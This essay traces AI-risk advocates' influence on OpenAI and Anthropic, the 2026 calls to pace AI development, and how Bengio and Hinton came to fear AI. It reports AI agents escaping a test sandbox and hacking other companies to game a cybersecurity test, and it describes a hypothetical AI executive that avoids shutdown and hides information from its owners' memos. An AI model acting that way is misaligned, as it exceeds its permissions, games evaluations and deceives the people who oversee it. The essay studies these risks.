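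Effective altruists tried to influence OpenAI from inside. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI had already announced $1 billion in pledges, so it could have managed without the grant, and Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to bring most of the benefit. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Because the two sides were friends, it is hard to say who was persuading whom.

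In November 2023, two years after Karnofsky left the board, the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A board seat gave advocates little power once the staff and the main investor opposed the board's decision, though it had seemed the most secure form of influence they could win at an AI company.

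Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether its founders had meant what they said about safety. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and his deputy of turning to moneymaking behind his back. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict. The jury therefore never ruled on the accusation itself, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk, who owned a competing AI company, had sued to slow down a rival, which he denied. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concluded that the trial had revealed the "flaws and outsize ambitions" of the few billionaires in charge of AI.

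The documents are better evidence of motive than the testimony, because they weren't written for a jury. In 2017 Musk wanted to be majority owner and chief executive of a new for-profit OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote back that Musk feared Hassabis would set up an AI dictatorship, and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure that let Musk set one up instead. In private notes from the same year, Greg Brockman, Altman's deputy, asked himself what would get him to $1 billion.

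So the same people both feared AI and wanted money and control. The fear may have made the struggle for control worse. Someone who believes that one company will decide humanity's future has a reason to want to run that company, and can easily see an ordinary desire for power as a duty.

### Anthropic

In 2011, Dario Amodei doubted that the institute's ideas made sense. He began working in AI in 2014 because he hoped it would speed up medical research. He writes that by 2016 he was working on AI's risks and was haunted by the question of whether to be in the field (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, of $124 million, in 2021.

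Amodei defends the company by arguing that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people building AI. He says a careful company can publish its safety methods, attract the best staff and shame others into matching it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

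Some independent evidence supports this. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that called for stronger safeguards as its models developed more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within nine months. They may also have been responding to governments, which had begun asking for such policies. Anthropic also held back a working chatbot in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it did not want to set off a race.

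OpenAI started the race anyway, and Anthropic joined it. Amodei concedes that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. But he is judging his own company, and he needs to compare its record with what would have happened without it. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and argued for caution there, or OpenAI might have had one fewer serious competitor pushing it to move faster.

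Even the founders' safety research had mixed effects. In 2017 Legg, Amodei and others published a method for training AI from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They wanted a way to teach a machine goals that nobody can write down. The same method later helped turn language models, which only continued a text, into assistants that follow instructions, and so helped make ChatGPT a success. Advocates had hoped to find safety projects that would appeal to AI researchers' existing tastes, and this one did, but it also gave the companies a much better product.

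### Would the companies have existed anyway?

There is strong evidence that AI would have advanced without the advocates. Google started Google Brain in 2011. The following year Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and large companies began competing to hire people who could build such networks. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. None of this depended on Yudkowsky's writing. Earlier in 2026 Amodei wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If so, it hardly matters who founded which AI company, including his own.

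Even if AI progress was inevitable, the advocates could still have made it happen sooner. Thiel backed DeepMind when very few investors would have considered a company that said it was building AGI, and he had the opportunity because he already supported the institute. DeepMind's success and its sale to Google then gave Musk and Altman their reason to start OpenAI. OpenAI made much larger language models than Google was willing to release, and after ChatGPT appeared, Google rushed out its own chatbot. Anthropic's founders learned their trade at OpenAI. Each company was founded partly in response to the one before, so the early investment may have had more effect than its size suggests. Hassabis was an unusually persuasive founder, though, and might well have found another backer within a year or two. The advocates could therefore plausibly have sped up AI development by roughly that much,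 though nobody can measure it.

Speeding up AI by a year or two may matter a lot. Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, and anyone who agrees should take losing that time seriously. But he wants extra time with today's models, which researchers can study. If advocates made the whole history of AI happen two years earlier, researchers would still have the same time with each model. They would lose two years of theory and institution-building before the models existed, which is a smaller loss for engineers than for legislators.

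The other reply to the charge, made by some of Yudkowsky's readers, is that he is too hard on himself, because powerful AI might otherwise have come from finance or from technology companies that never considered safety. Tallinn described Google Brain as such a place in Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019). He had heard that it had no safety researchers and that its culture was effectively against discussing the subject. He said DeepMind and OpenAI both had full-time safety staff, whom he called very competent. He thought OpenAI was in a much better position than DeepMind, because it had been concerned about safety from the start while DeepMind had "tacked" it on later.

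His comparison with Google Brain still seems fair, but his ranking of the other two looks worse in hindsight. Amodei's group left OpenAI the next year, and in 2024 the head of its long-term safety team resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A company's founding ideals seem to be a poor guide to how it will behave once it has investors, customers and rivals.

### Pressure for a slowdown in 2026

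If recruiting insiders was worth speeding up AI by a year or two, those insiders should be more willing to hold back when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The first real test came in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused its model training. He later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

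A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). Sutskever, Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Signers could keep making models more capable, so the letter by itself is only a public endorsement.

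Some signatories went further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies agreed on shared safety standards.

Technologists who believed AI was dangerous kept developing it partly because their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff and may barely delay dangerous AI. Persuading company leaders of the risk doesn't remove this problem, but it does make them more willing to accept a rule that binds everyone, and several of them began asking for one in 2026.

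### Amodei's proposals

In September Amodei called for the companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI incident had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

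1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with legal help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

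This was a large change from earlier the same year, when he wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He still rejects a halt, unlike MIRI.

He also defends his opposition to the pause that other technologists had called for in 2023. He writes that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is reasonable for laboratory work but weaker for politics, because laws, inspections and treaties take years to arrange, and that work can begin before dangerous models exist.

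According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Altman and Musk responded favourably within days, and Hassabis also backed the call. Altman and Hassabis headed the companies whose founding the advocates had influenced, while Musk had helped start one of them and now ran a competitor. No earlier appeal for restraint had won over so many people with the power to act on it.

Altman and Amodei both cited events that summer, not a better explanation of the argument, when they changed their position. Years of concern about AI risk may have helped them see sooner what it meant that agents had broken into other companies, but executives without that history might also have been alarmed.

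Karpf accepted that Amodei's worry might be genuine but objected to hearing it from him. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf thought that governments, not the industry, should decide how fast AI develops.

### Washington's answer

The US government showed little interest in doing so. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither President Trump nor Congress was hurrying to act. On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives and published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which contained voluntary safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating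 ambition*, critically summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei says that it recommended something like his embedded evaluators.

By late October, Washington had little patience left with AI leaders. Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that they were becoming "a monumental political liability". Early advocates had wanted famous technologists on their side because people would listen to them. This worked while the technologists were, or at least seemed to be, onlookers. Once they owned large parts of the AI industry, many politicians took their warnings as either advertising or an attempt to shut out competitors.

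At the end of November Amodei returned with an outline for legislation. Its five parts were risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider measures to pace the field. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the column, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), OpenAI's leaders said that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems.

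David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that suit it. The suspicion has some basis, since audits and evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, and if everyone waits equally long, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei also promises that companies can coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage. But the plan could still be right even if it suits Amodei, and Sacks's charge doesn't address the claim that AI is improving faster than anyone can make it safe. The limits would also apply to Anthropic, which could have avoided them by keeping quiet.

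### What Anthropic did without a law

Sincerity is easier to judge by what companies gave up voluntarily. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the wait over time.

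These are real changes in conduct, the fifth and hardest level of response, and a company selling shares to the public has good reason to avoid them. But they are small, since fourteen days is at most a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei called for a slowdown. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. Even if a six-week delay stopped all progress while it lasted, which it wouldn't, a company working at twice its former speed would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to (46 weeks × 2 ÷ 52). Amodei called the delay "very substantial", and it may be when compared with a rival that doesn't pause, but it would only partly offset the acceleration.

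Any binding version will have to come from a new Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI*), and the industry they will hear from is divided. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open-source AI.

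## What changed Yoshua Bengio's and Geoffrey Hinton's minds?

In the spring of 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both said publicly that the technology they had helped invent could lead to catastrophe. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Critics could answer Amodei's and Altman's warnings by pointing out that their companies sold AI. That was harder with Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, or Hinton, who left Google as he began to speak out. Both had heard the case for worrying years before and had carried on with their research.

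### A student in Bengio's laboratory

Bengio heard about AI risk from David Krueger, the master's student who complained in 2015 that the research priorities published with the open letter did not convey the urgency of the problem. Krueger was in AI because of Hinton. An admirer of Kurzweil had introduced him to the idea of superhuman AI at college, but Krueger (2023) writes in *Facing ai extinction* that he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. Then, in 2012, he took Hinton's online course on neural networks, which included a demonstration of a network that wrote text one character at a time. The text rambled, but the network also made up plausible new words. Krueger now thought human-level AI might be only a couple of decades away, and he was alarmed.

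In 2013 Krueger went to study under Bengio. He later told Canada's parliament that he had hoped to find that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned about AI risk. Instead he found that hardly anyone had thought about it, though a few were looking forward to AI replacing humanity. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth". He meant that an AI with grand goals would turn the planet, people included, into something more useful to it. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. Yudkowsky had advised in 2000 against giving people so much future shock that they run away, and Krueger's answer probably gave them too much.

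AI risk only became a regular topic in the laboratory after *Superintelligence* came out. Krueger's impression is that AI researchers would happily have gone on ignoring it if the press coverage hadn't annoyed them and made them feel they had to defend their field. Bengio thought the concerns came from people reading too much science fiction. He went on Radio Canada to play down the concerns, then posted the interview to his research group's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Krueger replied immediately. The thread grew to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

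Krueger agreed more with the alarmists than with their critics. He conceded that nobody had proved that an AI would seek power and survival by default, but thought these would be common intermediate goals for a system pursuing almost any reward. He quoted the letter's research priorities on why an AI might avoid being switched off. He answered the complaint about fear-mongering by saying that most of the public still thought of AI as science fiction, so some distortion in the press was acceptable if it raised awareness. He also recommended Kruel's interviews with experts, because journalists tended to rely on a couple of famous people. Some LessWrong members had feared that Kruel's letters would discourage researchers from taking up the subject, but Krueger could use the answers to show his colleagues what other researchers thought.

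The argument he remembers best came up in person, when Bengio said that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a bigger machine must be more intelligent. But the case for superhuman AI also relied on faster hardware, better algorithms and an AI's ability to redesign itself, which the whale example doesn't address.

There is little sign that the emails changed Bengio's mind, since he kept his view for about eight more years. Krueger wrote his account after Bengio had changed his mind, and he may remember Bengio's weakest arguments best. Krueger kept raising AI risk wherever he could, though he says the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field and researchers feared that discussing it would hurt their careers. In 2023 he initiated the statement on extinction risk that Bengio and Hinton signed.

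### From Russell's book to ChatGPT

Bengio read and evaluated a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that the book made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He still believed that AI research was good for society and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons.

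Bengio had several reasons for not worrying yet. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected AI to bring large benefits long before it became dangerous. He also thought human-level AI would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety measures for it. All of these reasons assumed there was plenty of time. Bengio had not found a mistake in Russell's argument about control, so if his forecast shortened, he would have few objections left.

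When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by what it did well. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 reasoned better a few months later, though he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the computing power and the training. This weakened his argument about whales, because a larger version of much the same design was more capable.

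Bengio also had evidence from his own work. He thought that what neural networks mainly lacked was deliberate reasoning, and he had spent more than two years on a method that might supply it. If he was close to filling that gap, others might be too. He changed his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

That spring Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. AutoGPT was another warning. It cheaply turned a chatbot into an agent that could act on the internet, the kind of program Tallinn had described to Karnofsky in 2011.

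TIME reports that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared the experience to thinking you have acted well all your life and then learning that you have been building a bomb. He wrote in his essay that people want to see themselves as good, so they brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments. He often thought of his grandson, then 20 months old. Tallinn used to ask listeners whether they had children, and that question might have worked on Bengio.

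Bengio was unhappy with his new opinion, and wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He was blunter about his earlier self in an October 2026 letter, which the newsletter Transformer published as *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio (2026) wrote that he had minimised his colleagues' arguments and fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing whatever let him continue the work he loved. He found this too hard to keep up once ChatGPT was released.

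This explanation is more credible than most accounts of a change of mind because it is unflattering, but it may be too harsh. In 2015 many people with no career in AI also thought, reasonably, that human-level AI was far off. Bengio's motives can explain why he did not look harder at the question, but they don't show that his forecast was dishonest. In 2023 he also warned that his new view might be biased, and said that people on both sides should examine the emotions behind their certainty.

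Bengio answered the remaining doubt with an example from physics. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio wants researchers to claim only what they can support, as Fermi did, but he wants decision-makers to take precautions, as Szilard did.

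### LawZero and the letter to his former students

Bengio now chairs an international panel on AI safety with representatives of 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, according to Nature's *It keeps me awake at night*. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that builds safer AI. It launched with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The governments of Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In the same interview he called for guardrails like those on nuclear weapons, including treaties.

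LawZero wants to build an AI that does not act in the world or pursue goals. It would monitor other AI systems and block any action it judged dangerous. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the organisation's formal safety case, a structured argument that the design is safe enough to use.

Bengio's design resembles the question-answering machine that Karnofsky proposed to Tallinn in 2011. Tallinn's objection also applies to it, because a simple added program could turn it into an agent, much as AutoGPT did with a chatbot. Bengio's system could still be useful if people handled it carefully, but it would have to be capable enough to understand the agents it monitored, and that capability would also make it more dangerous if misused.

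In his October 2026 letter, Bengio addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" and urged those who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. His advice is the opposite of Tallinn's "invest-to-be-heard" approach, and it could leave the field to less cautious people, as Baez had described in 2011. But OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to quit en masse. A large group leaving together over safety might have similar power, though one researcher resigning quietly probably wouldn't.

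### Hinton and Bostrom in London

Hinton already accepted a good part of the argument in 2015, when he gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting in London. Bostrom also spoke there, and complained that people tended either to think controlling AI was hopeless or to assume the problem would solve itself, and that both groups concluded they need do nothing. Khatchadourian later found the two men talking and reported their conversation in his profile of Bostrom, which The New Yorker also published as *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

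Hinton said that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked if he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual justifications, but he really found the prospect of discovery "too sweet", much as Robert Oppenheimer had said of the atomic bomb.

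Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but that otherwise less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

In May 2023 Hinton gave almost the same reason for pessimism, that he knew of no examples of more intelligent things "being controlled by less intelligent things", according to The Decoder (2023). He already thought in 2015 that a superhuman AI would be hard to control, so Bostrom did not have to persuade him of that. But he expected to be long dead by the time it mattered (he would be over 120 in 2070), and he said that curiosity kept him working. Better arguments about control could not have done much to change his timeline or his curiosity.

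### Copies that share what they learn

Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views and now expected AI to become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He thought the machines were already very close. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had not slept properly for months, and that it was as if aliens had landed and nobody had quite noticed because the aliens spoke such good English. In 2014, Hawking, Russell and their co-authors had also compared AI to an alien arrival, but one that was decades away.

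Large language models were part of what changed his mind, since they knew far more than any person. The other part was his explanation of how they managed it. On the Big Technology podcast, which CEOInterviews quotes, he says he had always believed that AI would become more intelligent by becoming more like the brain. Then he realised that digital AI had something much better than brains do. Hinton (2023) set out the argument in the abstract for *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, a lecture at MIT, and has repeated it in many talks since. It goes roughly as follows:

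1. A neural network keeps its knowledge in the strengths of its connections, which are numbers. The network learns by changing them.
2. A digital computer stores these numbers exactly. If another computer loads them, it can run the same network, so the network survives even if someone destroys the original machine. Hinton calls it immortal for this reason.
3. A brain is analog. Its connection strengths work only with the particular cells they connect, and nobody could use them in a different brain. When a person dies, whatever they haven't passed on is lost.
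4. People pass on knowledge slowly. Bengio gives a figure of 39 bits per second for speech, where a bit is the smallest unit of information, a single yes or no.
5. Copies of a digital network can each study different data, work out how they would change their connections, and then all apply the average of those changes. For example, suppose a connection has a strength of 0.50. One copy reads medical papers and would raise it by 0.04, while another reads court judgements and would raise it by 0.02. Both raise it by 0.03, to 0.53. After doing this for every connection, each copy has learned something from data that only the other has seen.
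6. If the network has a trillion connections, each exchange involves about a trillion bits, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. At 39 bits per second, someone would have to talk without a break for more than 800 years to pass on as much.

Hinton compared this to having 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it (Fortune, 2023). Digital networks can also use backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts them all to reduce it. No one has found a procedure for analog hardware that works nearly as well in very large networks. Hinton concluded that digital computers are probably much better than brains at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people. He thought people probably couldn't stop one that wanted to take control.

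This advantage requires different digital computers to do exactly the same calculation, which takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. The abstract of Hinton's May 2023 lecture in Cambridge (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023) describes an alternative in which each computer learns to use the quirks of its own hardware and needs very little power. Such a computer would be more like a brain, but its knowledge would be as hard to copy as a brain's.

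The 800-year figure somewhat overstates the gap, because a good teacher can compress years of work into a sentence and most of a trillion small changes to a network matter very little. Knowing more than anyone else is also different from thinking better, though that objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The basic point still holds, because people cannot merge what 10,000 of them have learned.

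The sharing argument does not show that a digital mind would want to harm anyone. Hinton suggested that AI should be less prone to religion and war, because it is immortal and did not evolve. He therefore said that the most urgent research question in AI was how to make sure that such systems "never want to take control". The sharing argument explains why this question may be urgent, but a listener who doubts that AI will have dangerous goals also needs the arguments from *Superintelligence* or Russell.

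### Hinton after Google

Hinton later said, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving Google anyway, although newspapers often wrote that he resigned to warn the world. He timed his departure so he could speak freely to the *New York Times* on 1 May 2023. At a conference two days after the interview appeared, he said, "I'm sounding the alarm", and Brown reports that he gave both his age and his change of mind as reasons for leaving.

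Since then Hinton has treated warning people as his job, saying that he is too old for research. Winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 made it easier for him to get an audience. In November 2026 he shared the stage at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with the safety researcher Paul Christiano (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The same month he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" and said he was pleased that Anthropic was warning about its own technology (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

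His main proposal draws on the exception he mentioned in London, that a baby gets its way with its more intelligent mother because she cares about it and can't bear to hear it cry. Hinton told Zhao that people should build AI with similar "maternal instincts" and accept that "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother". Such an AI could rewrite its own code but would not want to stop caring about people, just as most mothers would not choose to stop loving their children. If one AI mother went rogue, others would have to restrain it.

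Soares had made the same point about rewriting in 2015, and it is a good reason to think the right goals would last. But nobody knows how to give a machine maternal instincts. Evolution took a very long time to produce them in animals, with many failures. Hinton's proposal is mostly useful for describing what alignment should achieve to people who still imagine that they will give a superhuman AI orders.

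Hinton says he has no "guilty regret", meaning regret for doing something he knew was wrong at the time. When he began, he expected AI to be mostly good, and he thinks progress would have come only a week or two later without him. This explanation fits his early career better than it fits 2015, when he told Bostrom that governments would use AI to terrorise people and that he was continuing his research because discovery was sweet. He has since said that people might have been better off never developing AI, as TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reported in November 2026.

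### Argument, new systems and freedom to speak

New systems best explain *when* Bengio changed his mind. He had argued with Krueger in 2015 and read Russell's draft by 2019, but he didn't change course until the months after ChatGPT's release. He gave this explanation himself in 2023 and 2026. But ChatGPT can't be the whole reason, because millions of people used it that winter and most saw a helpful chatbot or a way to do homework. To see it as a warning about losing control, people needed to know the argument that a more capable AI might not do what people intend, which Bengio had already learned from Russell. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, saw the same systems and was not persuaded.

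Freedom to speak explains little in Bengio's case. By 2019 he had a secure professorship and a Turing Award that made him hard to ignore, yet he read Russell's book that year and carried on with his work. The obstacle was his attachment to that work, which he had to overcome while still doing it. A young researcher in Krueger's position had more to fear from colleagues, which may be one reason famous scientists found it easier to speak once they were convinced.

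The new systems explain even more of Hinton's change of mind, because he had agreed since at least 2015 that people would struggle to control a superhuman AI. He then concluded from his own reasoning about digital and biological minds that the systems might soon surpass people. Retirement probably did not create this belief, since he had spoken gloomily about AI in front of a reporter while he worked for Google, but it affected when and how loudly he spoke. A senior Google employee could hardly have toured the world saying that AI might take over, so without his retirement the public might have heard much less from him.

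Other researchers influenced both men at the end. Bengio credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture with explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman, though Bengio had already signed the pause letter. Hinton told Lazarus that he talked regularly with his former student Ilya Sutskever, who was also worried. Bengio thanks Krueger in his 2023 essay, but only in a list of 15 people and without mentioning the emails. He discusses only Russell's and Hinton's arguments at length. Both are eminent in his field, which supports Tallinn's view that most influential people want to hear an argument from someone they respect.

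The Future of Life Institute soon used Bengio's and Hinton's names to recruit others. The Logic describes an email in which the institute mentioned their involvement to persuade someone who had signed the pause letter to sign the statement on extinction too.

Earlier exposure probably made both changes quicker. Bengio knew he hadn't worried because he thought human-level AI was far away, and once he gave up that belief, he didn't have to work out the rest from the beginning. Tallinn, who began with no such background, read for most of a year, but he also had no working chatbot to look at, so the comparison is unfair to the arguments he read. Exposure might have slowed Bengio down for a while, since he had dismissed the danger on the radio and in front of his students, and people find it hard to retract public statements. But if Krueger and Russell had waited until 2023 to raise the subject,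 Bengio would have had to understand the argument and the new systems in the same winter.

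## Which arguments and materials work on AI researchers when tested?

Several people have tested arguments about AI risk on less famous AI researchers, though no experiment could show which argument would have persuaded Bengio or Hinton sooner. In February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates explained the argument for AI risk and let the researchers respond to it, whereas Kruel's emails had asked experts for their opinions without presenting the argument.

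### An AI chief executive

Gates began by saying that deep learning had taken off in 2012, that ten years later GPT-3 could write text, translate and do a little programming and mathematics, and that the field kept attracting money and talent. Gates then asked whether AI would ever be able to do every job people now do, including a chief executive's, and if so, when.

Then Gates asked the researcher to imagine such an AI chief executive. Its owner tells it to maximise profit, but also to avoid exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to express wishes like these as mathematical goals that a machine can pursue. Gates asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will therefore fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

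The last step applies Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis to an office setting. The AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It has no survival instinct, but it can't reach its goal while switched off. If people approve its plans on the basis of a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would make them refuse.

| Claim | Researchers who agreed at some point |
|---|---|
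| AI this capable will arrive eventually | 73 of 97 (75%) |
| It will fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and this is dangerous | 55 of 95 (58%) |
| It will have a reason to avoid being shut down or limited, and this is dangerous | 55 of 91 (60%) |
| "I might work on this problem" | 13 of 55 (24%) |

These figures overstate agreement, because the analysts counted anyone who ever called an argument valid. Fifty-eight people also called the argument about designers' intentions invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have taken both sides in a single conversation. One person classified most of the answers, and nobody checked all the classifications. Gates also tended not to ask researchers about working on the problem if they had rejected the earlier steps, so the true share who were interested was probably below 24%.

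The most common objections were that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that they would test systems before releasing them, that nobody would give an AI such a badly chosen goal, that people have conflicting goals too, and that AI doesn't need to do exactly what people intend. Most of these depend on the assumption that somebody will prevent the danger, and few contradict the claim that an AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous. An advocate who hears them should probably talk less about how bad the wrong goals would be and more about how testing could fail. The memo example is useful here because an AI that hides information from its owner might also hide it from a tester.

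Seventeen researchers said people misusing AI was the bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Those who thought highly capable AI would never come were less likely to accept the other steps of the argument. Of the 73 who did expect it, only 32% thought it might come within 50 years. The objection that such AI is far off or will never come has become much weaker since 2022.

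Researchers in some specialities were more receptive than others. The argument about designers' intentions was rejected by 57% of computer vision researchers but only 30% of reinforcement-learning researchers. Reinforcement-learning researchers specify rewards as part of their work and often see programs earn them in unintended ways, so Gates may have been describing something they had already seen. But each group had only 19 people, and the analysts compared many groups, so some differences this large would turn up by chance.

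### What the researchers did next

In July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new at work.

The question about lasting effects did not ask which way people's beliefs had moved, so someone who came away more certain that the argument was wrong could truthfully have answered yes. People who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions were less likely than everyone else to report a lasting effect (45% against about 60%), but about twice as likely to have done something new at work (19% against 9%).

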